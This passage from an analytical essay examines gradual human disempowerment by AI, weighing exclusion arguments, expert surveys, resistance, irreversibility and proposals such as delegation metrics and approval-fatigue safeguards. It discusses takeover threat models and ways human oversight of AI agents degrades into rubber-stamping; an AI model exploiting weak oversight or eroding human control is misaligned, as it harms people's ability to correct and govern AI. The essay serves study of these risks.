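### Checking the list

One way to test these complaints is to look for the missing risks in a large catalogue. Slattery and colleagues at MIT gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and sorted most of them into 24 categories. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts the same categories and reproduce the definition of each. The table compares these definitions with some of the risks critics have named.

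| Risk | Raised by | In the definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Swali, Sanjay | Yes, under fraud and manipulation |
| Biased decisions about jobs or benefits | Swali, Sanjay | Yes, under discrimination |
| Medical AI that works less well for women | Swali | Yes, under unequal performance |
| Bad working conditions for data labellers | Sanjay | Partly; the definition covers bad jobs that result from using AI |
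| Damage to the environment | Sanjay | Yes |
| Dispossession of communities | Sanjay | Not mentioned |
| Capture of Indigenous knowledge | Sanjay | Not mentioned |
| No voice in AI governance | Sanjay, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Not mentioned; "governance failure" means weak or outdated rules |
| Rights violations that lead to collapse | Müller and Spielkamp | Only as separate risks |

The definitions cover harms from using AI well, but they cover harms from making it, and the harm of having no say in decisions about it, less completely. This gives the exclusion argument some support, because data labellers and people displaced by AI projects are among those least likely to write a risk framework. But the definitions are only a few lines long, and some of the 1,725 entries beneath them may describe these harms in detail. A broad category can also include a harm without naming it. The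 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, covers threats ranging from biased algorithms to loss of control over AI, so official reports do not ignore social harms.

A risk can also be hard to recognise when a catalogue records its parts separately. Gradual disempowerment falls under at least four of Saeri and colleagues' 24 categories: loss of human agency, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and governance failure. Experts who rate the categories one at a time don't have to consider what would happen if all four problems got worse together. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories separate risks that interact, and they cite *Gradual Disempowerment* when they discuss the concentration of power. Kasirzadeh's criticism of fragmented risk frameworks applies here more directly than the argument from exclusion does.

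### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

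The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information if organisations carried on as they were. The average ratings for these five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

The experts then assumed that governments and organisations would take sensible and affordable precautions. On average, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. These were dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and concentration of power (11%). The last three are social or environmental harms, and this largely male and Western panel rated them almost as likely to cause catastrophe as the first two, which usually dominate safety summits. This is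 good evidence against the idea that such a group will automatically overlook social and environmental harms.

The 10% figures deserve less trust. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher odds of disaster than skilled forecasters do. Experts also rated severity only in their own areas, and may overrate problems they have spent years on. At most 34 rated environmental harm, compared with as many as 163 for AI that is hard to interpret. A $100 billion loss is also far less severe than human extinction, so these ratings are weak evidence of how many of the experts fear extinction.

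A separate question avoided the problem of specialists rating their own subjects by letting all the experts choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it had ranked twentieth for severity. The experts apparently worried about people's dependence on AI more than they expected it to cause a measurable disaster. A priority list based on severity alone would place this concern near the bottom, even though it is close to the centre of the case for gradual disempowerment.

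The study can't show whether a different panel would have identified different risks. Its experts chose from a fixed list, so they could change the ranking but not add a risk that was absent from all 74 earlier lists. Saeri and colleagues also don't report whether answers differed between men and women or between regions. The data are public, but the panel is too small for much of this analysis. With 71 women and 184 men, a concern chosen by about a quarter of the panel would need a gap of roughly 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Only two experts were from Africa, too few for any meaningful regional comparison that includes the continent.

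### Whether the missing people would disagree

Studies of AI risk have compared experts by job more often than by sex or region. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and grouped them into safety researchers, academics and people in industry.

Views about AI also appear to differ by gender and region. In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that men among American AI experts were much more likely than women to expect AI to benefit the country over the next twenty years. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America. Both results concern general expectations about AI, and someone can be more pessimistic than her colleagues, or expect powerful AI sooner, without having thought of any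 risk they missed.

Surveys of the public come closer to comparing lists of risks. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) gives the share of women among people who named each of a range of AI risks:

| Risk | People who named it | Share who were women |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of creativity | 1,496 | 57% |
| Mental health | 490 | 57% |
| Job displacement | 1,864 | 54% |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 51% |
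| Disinformation | 1,402 | 50% |
| Data privacy | 1,205 | 49% |
| Climate impact | 426 | 48% |
| Bias | 676 | 46% |

Hundreds of people, including many men and many women, named each of these risks. The differences between men and women are mostly in emphasis. A panel with more women might rank creativity and mental health higher, but men would already have listed both. Men and women were almost equally represented among those who worried about losing human agency, the concern closest to gradual disempowerment.

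Women were only 46% of the people who named bias as a risk, which is surprising because feminist critics often cite it as one that male experts neglect. "Bias" may be a word that people learn from reading about AI rather than from experience. A woman whose job application was rejected by a biased system would usually not know why, so the people affected wouldn't raise the risk until somebody investigated the system. This is a problem for the idea that affected groups notice risks first, but it also shows why a survey about abstract categories may miss what people know. Asking her how many interviews she had got might be much more useful.

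Attitudes to AI differ more clearly between groups than lists of risks do. George and Manalese report that in a Californian survey, 36% of men and 18% of women thought AI would improve the state's economy, while 16% of men and 8% of women supported government use of AI for personal or community decisions. Such differences could affect a committee's decision on whether to adopt a system like the housing model, even if all its members had the same list of risks.

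### Two research communities

Some of the narrowing may come from the split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who often work on related problems but rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

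The significance of the first figure depends on the relative size of the two fields. With random pairing, about half of all collaborations would stay within one field if the fields were equally large, and about 68% would if one were four times the size of the other. So 80% suggests some separation, but it could be milder than it sounds. The second figure is more worrying because it means the exchange of ideas depends on a few people, who could change jobs or lose their funding.

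Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for gaps in research on existential risk. They searched two academic databases, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers from the 233 results, and read the remaining 81 closely. They found that these papers rarely considered politics, infrastructure, what people in society might do, or the power of large technology companies. Anyone judging whether gradual disempowerment is likely would need to study those subjects.

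But Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, four months before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out. They also left out blogs and reports from research institutes, where much of the debate takes place. Christiano's account of a slow catastrophe, for example, was an online post. They selected papers that focus on existential risk, so a paper on how automation weakens trade unions wouldn't appear unless it also mentioned something like human extinction. Their review is therefore good evidence that one body of papers neglected politics, but weaker evidence that researchers in general did.

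AI safety research also covers more than its reputation suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed work and found a great deal on practical problems with current systems. They worry that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, researchers who care about other dangers may feel that the field isn't for them. This could unintentionally exclude people regardless of their race, gender, profession or country.

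### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other harms

Many of these critics think that attention to extinction leads to neglect of people whom AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe did.

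This is strong evidence about how headlines affect the public in the short term. It is less relevant to summit organisers, because a reader can worry about two things at once, but organisers can fit only so many sessions into two days. Research funders face the same limit, as did the cities where Crenson found issues competing for attention. An experiment could test the critics' main complaint by giving officials a fixed budget and seeing what they cut after a briefing on extinction.

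Müller and Spielkamp argue that some people put extinction first because of their ethical theory. They criticise longtermism, as held by philosophers who think that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an extinction that would rule out a trillion future lives. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected benefit of a million lives, which is greater than that of almost any project that only helps people now. Anyone who accepts that calculation will nearly always give extinction priority, regardless of who else takes part in the decision.

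If this is right, the disagreement is about values and how to handle tiny probabilities rather than about missing knowledge. But many people who worry about AI catastrophe don't rely on calculations based on tiny probabilities. They think the chance is closer to one in ten and that people alive today would be among the dead, which would be reason enough to act under almost any ethical theory.

Advocates of work on catastrophic risk also reply that others once dismissed them. In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) devotes much of a chapter to how his fellow AI researchers had dismissed the problem. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the subject was once confined to expert circles and science fiction.

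Their experience supports the claim that institutions can ignore a serious warning for years, and helps explain why some of them resent being accused of dominating the debate. But Russell was a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, and others who shared his concern had wealthy donors. They could pay for research, found institutes and wait. Powerful people also ignored warnings from Clear Fork Valley's coal miners, who had far less money and time to keep repeating them. The comparison suggests that an unpopular concern can get onto the agenda if its supporters have enough resources, roughly as the exclusion argument would predict.

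### What gets money and laws

Müller and Spielkamp say the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They see this as part of a pattern in which concern about superintelligence receives outsized resources. They also report that a fellowship funded by the same foundation placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who later led the US Senate's work on AI policy.

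The fellowship is good evidence of access. The funding figure is harder to interpret because Müller and Spielkamp give no comparable total for work on discrimination, labour or privacy. A large sum for one cause doesn't prove that another lost funding. Open Philanthropy grew out of an organisation that looked for the most effective charities, so if it had not funded AI safety, it might have spent more on malaria or farm animals rather than on audits of hiring software. A government research council with a fixed AI budget would be a better place to look for displacement, since money for one AI problem there is more likely to come from another.

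Bareis and colleagues also point to political influence. They cite Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech, and Bengio, who later chaired a working group on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. But the governor vetoed the bill, and California did not pass a narrower law until 2025. Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to put existential risk at the centre of American policy, since he has publicly ridiculed such fears.

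Legislators have acted on some of the harms that critics called neglected. George and Manalese mention the Take It Down Act, an American law of 2025 that makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to two, although men held more than 70% of the seats. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them had campaigned for such a law and spoken to legislators. They had no seats, votes or research budget, but they could prove the harm had happened and describe it in terms that few legislators wanted to oppose. A data labeller who wants higher pay from an AI company, by contrast, would face better-organised opposition.

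## Whether exclusion accumulates and hides further loss of influence

The teenage girls who campaigned against deepfakes had no seats in Congress, but their warning still got through. Joining the argument from exclusion to the thesis of gradual disempowerment gives a reason to expect fewer such successes in future. The combined argument has five steps:

1. An institution removes a group from its decisions, or replaces the people who did a job with AI.
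2. The warnings those people would have given stop reaching the institution.
3. With fewer warnings coming in, the institution appears to be working well, so there seems to be less need to include the missing people.
4. The institution moves further decisions to fewer people or to AI.
5. Loss of influence is itself something the missing people might have warned about, so it goes unnoticed for longer.

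This argument is pieced together from writers who each make only part of it. Sahoo links lost human capacity to further delegation, but doesn't ask which groups lose their say. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe a general pattern in which a threat wears down people's ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang can take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, with each success making the next one easier. They suggest that this pattern could explain why people might fail to stop a danger even when it becomes very bad. But they write about whole societies and organisations, and say little about the groups within them.

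The best evidence for the second and third steps comes from India's village councils, where the process ran in reverse. Once women held seats, more women apparently reported crimes against them, and recorded crime against women rose. An official who judged the councils by those figures would have concluded that including women had made the villages more dangerous. If he had then removed the women, recorded crime would probably have fallen. Gaventa's coal miners, who stopped complaining after repeated defeats, also fit these steps. The fourth step has much less support. Testing it would require following one institution through several rounds of exclusion, and the researchers who studied villages, steel towns and hill farms didn't do that.

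The process can also break down on its own, because an unreported risk can still cause harm that people cannot ignore. Dutch officials wrongly accused families of fraud for years, but the scandal eventually helped to bring down the government. A commenter on Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt's post makes this objection, arguing that people neglected airport security before the attacks of September 2001 and that the government then tightened it too much. The commenter thinks that institutions notice and fight back when they are attacked, and worries more about a single sudden blow.

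Exclusion should therefore accumulate most easily where the missed risks don't lead to anything like an attack. A slow loss of influence is likely to be such a risk because it may even feel pleasant. Another reader of the same post points out that someone who types one line and gets back a finished video will feel more powerful, although the AI supplied nearly all the details.

### What each exclusion costs

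Some invented figures show how much exclusion could matter. Suppose caseworkers, tenants, landlords and a homelessness charity each have a 30% chance of noticing any given fault in the city's housing model. If their chances are independent, all four miss a fault 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one notices it 76% of the time. The table shows what happens as the city stops listening to one group after another. In the middle column, half of the faults are noticed by either all the groups or none, and the groups' chances of noticing the other half are independent.

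| Groups the city listens to | Independent views | Half shared | Identical views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 53% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If all four groups notice the same things, excluding three of them does not reduce what the city detects. The argument therefore depends on how much the groups differ in what they notice, and the evidence on situated knowledge only partly settles this. The patents on women's health suggest considerable overlap, since Koning estimates that the existing inventors produced only slightly fewer of them than a profession with equal numbers of women and men would have.

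If the groups' views are independent, each exclusion hides more faults than the one before. Out of 100 faults, the city loses sight of about 10 when it drops the first group, another 15 when it drops the second, and another 21 when it drops the third. The first exclusion hides the fewest because the remaining groups still notice most of what the excluded group noticed. Of the 30 faults that tenants notice, someone else also notices about 20. A manager who checked the tenants' record before dropping them could truthfully report that most of their complaints were redundant. If he relied on that finding when he dropped the next two groups, he would badly underestimate how many more faults the city would miss.

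Anyone who used the city's records to measure the model's quality would also see a steady improvement, because the number of recorded faults falls from 76 to 30 even though the model has the same 100 faults throughout.

These figures assume that groups fall silent once the city excludes them, which is too pessimistic for a country with newspapers and courts. Suppose half of their warnings still reach the city, so that each excluded group has a 15% chance of alerting it to a fault. With one group inside and three outside, the city would learn of 57% of faults instead of 30%. An open press would therefore make exclusion hide far fewer risks, even if the city never gave the excluded groups a seat.

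AI could also take over some of the work of spotting faults. An independent AI checker that caught about 66% of faults would fully make up for the three missing groups, and it might be cheaper and able to keep checking for longer than any of them. But the checker's errors have to differ from the housing model's. If both systems come from the same company and were trained on the same case files, they may both miss what happens to families in informal sublets.

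### Excluded by people or displaced by AI

In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, had almost no explicit influence over their city, because officials kept most of them from voting. But the residents still had implicit influence, because they bought most of the bus company's tickets. For more than a year they refused to ride its segregated buses, which cost the company heavily. The boycott ended in victory when a lawsuit over the segregation succeeded in the Supreme Court.

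Residents of the city with the automated housing office are in nearly the opposite position. They can all vote and sue, but the office no longer needs most of the people who used to run it. Both cases are exclusion, but different things might end them. Groups that other people exclude can sometimes force their way in because somebody needs them. The notes to podcaster Rob Wiblin's interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this idea more broadly, describing liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If Duvenaud is right, AI could remove the main reason for including anyone, even people whose rights now seem secure.

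Someone can suffer both exclusions at once. A data labeller who lives in a country without free elections, and whose employer replaces her with software, can neither vote out her government nor threaten to strike. The combined argument is most plausible for people like her, and least plausible for citizens of a democracy who have lost their leverage at work but can still remove their government.

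The two cases also differ in who has a reason to object. Montgomery's white officials benefited from segregation, or thought they did. If AI displaced people in general, the powerful would eventually lose too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if everyone were about to lose everything, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to prevent it. It adds that a gradual loss would give people time to understand the problem and, with AI's help, respond much better than they could today. On this view, most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, while sudden takeovers and coups need attention now because people may have no chance to respond once they begin.

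One possible reply, based on the reconstructed argument, is that if AI displaces the least powerful people first, the early warnings will come from the people institutions are least likely to believe. By the time a minister or chief executive personally feels the loss of influence, few people may still know how to run things without AI.

So far, though, AI hasn't displaced people in that order. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and software engineers at AI companies are well paid, articulate and close to the people in charge. If they thought they were losing influence, they could tell the chief executive in person. They are much better placed than Gaventa's miners were, so an early warning from them is more likely to be heard. But many of them own shares in the companies, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

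### Whether "humanity" had influence to lose

Dutch families accused of fraud, the miners of Clear Fork Valley and the president of the United States have never shared power in any useful sense, though the phrase "human disempowerment" can suggest that people once held power collectively and might now lose it. A critic might say that if influence was always this uneven, the threat is to people who are used to being heard, but the thesis presents it as a threat to everyone.

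Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their first claim is that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. In a footnote, they explain that they don't mean these systems are just or ethical, or fully satisfy anyone. They claim only that AI threatens whatever alignment with human preferences already exists. This protects the argument from the charge of complacency, but makes the first claim hard to test, because they set no minimum level of satisfaction.

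Even in rich democracies, researchers dispute how much ordinary people get their way. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with the rich or with organised interests. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans had wanted the same thing on about nine in ten of those questions, so ordinary citizens often got what they wanted. If both are right, many people's interests depend on somebody more powerful happening to agree with them. AI could end that agreement without changing any rule, for example if rich people no longer needed good public schools to supply their companies with workers.

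Slavery is a harder case for the thesis that institutions treat people well because they need them. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers but gave them almost nothing in return. Dependence gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need, and the owners used violence to prevent that. The thesis therefore holds best for people who are free to leave, organise or refuse. People without those freedoms have less influence for AI to take away.

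Treating humanity as one party can also hide who loses influence. Suppose, as a simplified example, that landlords have 60% of the influence over a city's housing policy and tenants have 40%. After the city adopts AI, landlords have 65%, tenants have 5%, and the other 30% follows whatever the AI systems favour. Humanity's share has fallen from 100% to 70%, but landlords have gained influence and tenants have lost seven-eighths of theirs. A report that gave only humanity's total would understate the tenants' loss and would not show that the landlords had no reason to object.

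*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that this kind of outcome could come about without a plot. An elite could let markets, competition and cultural change run their course while everyone else became powerless. The result would look much like a successful coup, but people watching for coups would have nothing to detect.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes several senses in which AI could disempower humanity and concludes that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, which we have only speculative grounds to expect. He is discussing takeovers, but the same caution applies to slower routes to disempowerment. If tenants have lost their say over housing policy, that is not yet evidence that landlords, ministers and the owners of AI companies will lose theirs.

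The objection therefore changes the thesis more than it refutes it, making universal disempowerment look less likely but disempowerment of most people more likely. It also brings the thesis closer to the argument from exclusion, because the landlords who still have influence in the example are best placed to decide whether anyone measures the tenants' loss.

### Whether people would resist

In the most developed criticism of gradual scenarios, Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička also objects that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback.

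Jedlička first argues that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If the public blames AI for a round of redundancies, the political effect is much the same even if bad management was the real cause. Such beliefs can lead to organised action. His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He thinks today's resistance could grow larger, because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

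Jedlička expects people to organise on the other side too. Employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI could form a wealthy bloc of "AI-loyalists", while people who have lost jobs or autonomy could become their opponents. Psychology might push people into either camp. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and research on reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened. A teenager brought up partly by an AI companion might defend it fiercely or come to hate it.

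Countries would also diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protection and social insurance than the United States, and China's government has much tighter control over companies. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to produce the global loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, use or regulation. This could happen before the AI they fear exists, and might prevent anyone from building it.

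One defence of the scenarios is that they were never meant as forecasts. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Bales compares his account, in which several harms from AI worsen one another, to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail. Engineers look for failures plausible enough to prepare for, without having to show that they will happen. Bales openly leaves out benefits that might offset the harms, such as AI that helps defenders more than hackers, because he wants to examine the worst cases. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are. Kulveit and colleagues claim more when they write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", a phrase that Jedlička quotes against them, though a trend that provokes enough opposition may naturally stop.

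Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt and argue that AI could weaken the means of resistance. Jedlička says they simply assume that an AI-assisted security force would contain a revolution, but past resistance gives their argument some support. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, but they won because studios still needed scripts. The strike would have achieved much less if the studios could have produced good shows without them. The Swing riots are evidence against the argument. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them by far the most effective machine-breaking of the nineteenth century, although the rioters were poor farm labourers with little organisation.

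The effect of surveillance on this is hard to predict, for a reason the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978. He imagined a hundred people in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join if one person is already rioting, a third will join if two are, and so on, until everyone is rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots. A government could prevent the whole riot by using cameras to identify the one or two people most likely to start it and stopping them. But a small mistake, such as a clumsy arrest that angered a few bystanders, could lead everyone else to join. Jedlička cites work of this kind to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them.

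Reactions up to late 2026 support Jedlička's claim that people would not stay passive. He lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and union bargaining over its use. Governments also responded, with the UN's scientific panel and the White House accord. But Jedlička concedes that the protests were too small to halt the spread of AI. Neither the panel nor the accord is binding, so both fall far short of a social singularity. Meanwhile, Claude was leading a growing share of Anthropic's AI research.

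Most of this resistance concerned jobs, creative work or catastrophe rather than the slow loss of influence, but it can still preserve influence. A union that stops a city from replacing its caseworkers preserves their implicit influence even if no member has heard of gradual disempowerment. People can therefore obstruct a process they haven't recognised, which is a weakness in the fifth step of the combined argument. They are less likely to obstruct the parts that eliminate no jobs, such as the use of a model to select which options a committee sees.

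Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail. He says that a government could suppress an upheaval and emerge stronger, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves is no guarantee against AI that is cleverer than people. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. The remaining disagreement is over whether people could still change course by the time unrest came.

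### What would make the loss permanent

Gary took thirteen years longer than East Chicago to act on its polluted air. This failure to act was harmful, but people could correct it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could be "effectively irreversible". This is a much stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out what that evidence would have to show. The loss of influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way left to restore it, though they might still be alive and prosperous. Delegating decisions to AI, even on a large scale, is not enough, because people may still have the authority to take those decisions back, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each stage, from handing over authority to losing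 the means of recovery, requires its own argument.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) predicts a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions, creativity, care or leadership. People might then gradually lose skills such as critical thinking. But people may still be able to choose something that makes no economic sense. Cities pay for juries, which are slow and untrained, because they want ordinary people to judge certain cases. A city could likewise pay for human caseworkers who were worse than an AI model at most of the job. Recovery after the tipping point would therefore be expensive, but it could become impossible only if people lost the skills they needed.

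The housing office shows how a recoverable loss of expertise can become one that the office can't reverse alone. Suppose an experienced caseworker can train two recruits at a time, and training takes two years, after which the recruits can train others. With six experienced caseworkers left, the office would have eighteen after two years and fifty-four after four, more than the forty it started with. With only one left, it would take eight years to pass forty. With none left, it couldn't start without outside help. Each retirement removes one caseworker, but the last does far more damage than the others because it leaves nobody to train recruits.

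Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt call such a point a critical threshold and argue that it usually comes well before total loss. A society may pass several thresholds, each of which makes a further degree of weakness permanent. They divide the ability to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), coordination, and implementation. Exclusion mainly damages reasoning. The council might never hear about the families in sublets, but it could still help them if a newspaper took up their case. Displacement by AI mainly damages implementation, since a council that understood the problem perfectly might have nobody who could take over from the model. A city with both problems would be much harder to rescue than a city with only one.

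In many past cases, help came from outside. India's national constitution opened the village councils to women, and the threat of state or federal action helped persuade Gary to act. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt also allow for this, saying that a spiral may become impossible to stop without outside intervention. A city that had lost its caseworkers could borrow some from a neighbour, but not if every city had automated its housing office in the same decade.

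This gives Jedlička's point about uneven adoption more weight than he does. If some countries kept human administrators, judges and engineers for twenty years longer than others, they would preserve the skills needed to recover and show that a modern state can run without handing everything to AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition puts countries that hold out at a disadvantage. For the loss to be permanent worldwide, that pressure would have to make nearly all of them give in, including rich countries that could afford to be less efficient.

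People might also be slow to discover that they had passed a threshold. A reader of Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt's post compares the problem to a bank failure, because a bank can look sound until customers ask for their money. Similarly, a city that still has the legal right to switch off its housing model can't be sure it is able to until it tries.

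## Proposals for keeping people in decisions

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations find out in advance whether people could take over from AI. This addresses only one way people lose their place in decisions. They may also fail to notice the loss, give up the decision itself, or belong to a group that never had a say.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of intervention: measuring people's loss of influence, preventing AI from gaining too much, strengthening people's influence, and "system-wide alignment", which means working out how an economy, a state and a culture full of AI could keep serving people. They offer these as directions to investigate and expect some to be only stopgaps.

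### Seeing the loss

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely read or watched material people create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand the law. Legislative complexity is an ambiguous measure because tax codes were getting longer well before AI. Unsupervised spending is a clearer sign of delegation. If a hospital's software ordered £2 million of supplies on its own last year and £40 million this year, the hospital has delegated much more of its purchasing to the software.

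Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop evaluations of how AI affects human decision-making. Developers already test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux says nobody has had a comparable way to assess the effect on human agency, and that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to provide one. But the same model might draft letters in one housing office and decide cases in another. An audit would therefore have to examine how particular offices use a model, which takes much longer than testing it once before release.

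Their recommendation to monitor decisions over many years avoids this problem, but the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a city sets an alarm to go off if people's share of decisions falls by a fifth within a year. The share could fall by 10% every year for a decade without setting it off, leaving people with about a third of their original share. The city would do better to compare each year with the first. Even then, the managers who delegate the decisions usually keep the records, and they aren't obliged to act on a bad figure.

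### Keeping the decision

Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI's freedom to own assets or trade in markets. They also suggest taxing revenue from AI and using some of the money to subsidise human participation.

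The main difficulty is competition. Suppose a bank pays £2 million a year for people to review its loan refusals. A rival that drops the reviews can offer cheaper loans. A government could remove this advantage by taxing the rival £1 million and giving the money to the first bank, but a foreign lender that skipped the reviews and escaped the tax would still be £1 million better off than either. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the more a restriction costs, the more reason people have to get round it. They also worry that if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies could end up in the countries where people have the least power.

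Competition is strongest between armies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper, and that refusing could look irresponsible. The paper also gives rivals a reason to agree on limits. A country might prefer its enemy's weapons to stay under human authority, even if it doesn't trust those humans, because a person can refuse an order and a fully autonomous system might have no compassion. Each side would still need to check that the other was complying, and software is much harder to inspect than a missile silo.

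Kulveit and colleagues' third kind of intervention would give people stronger tools of their own: faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI whose output people can understand without help from more AI. They caution that giving voters more direct power may not always help, since it could leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. System-wide alignment is the most ambitious of the four kinds and the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could run much of society while people kept real influence, so a legislator could do little with the idea yet except fund research.

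### When a signature means little

A law that requires a person to approve each decision can't easily make her think about it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an AI agent has to follow long plans, judge each step and foresee side effects while trying to do her own work. After enough requests for approval, she stops reading them closely. She also gets less practice at the work she would need to understand in order to object.

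Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation, though some of their evidence about AI agents is preliminary or comes from users' own accounts. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, so a tired person's approval of a bad action could teach a later model that the action was good.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many approval requests may start approving by habit, which leaves them with only nominal authority. It suggests adding some friction so that people have to stop and think about the decisions the system flags. Mitchell and colleagues would also have employers rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and keep up their skills in the underlying work.

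In the housing office, six caseworkers who each sign ninety summaries a day approve 540 decisions without examining any of them properly. The city could instead give each caseworker nine full files a day, chosen at random, to decide before seeing the model's answer, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything for the same reason. The caseworkers would have about fifty minutes for each file and would together decide roughly 1,080 a month. If the model wrongly refused 2% of families, they could expect to come across about twenty-two of its mistakes each month, which might be enough to notice that most involved informal sublets.

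But nobody would look at the other 486 decisions each day unless a family appealed. A rule that counted signatures would forbid this arrangement and allow the old one, even though the new one involves much more human judgment. A minimum requirement for participation should therefore cover people's time and information as well as their presence.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that this discussion concentrates on the official. It argues that the central question is whether the person affected by a decision can understand, question and change it. This suggests an inexpensive safeguard, which is to show people their records before deciding. A caseworker with five minutes may never discover that the model has the wrong number of children on file, but the mother could see the error in seconds. She would still need someone with the authority to correct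 it.

### Keeping the knowledge

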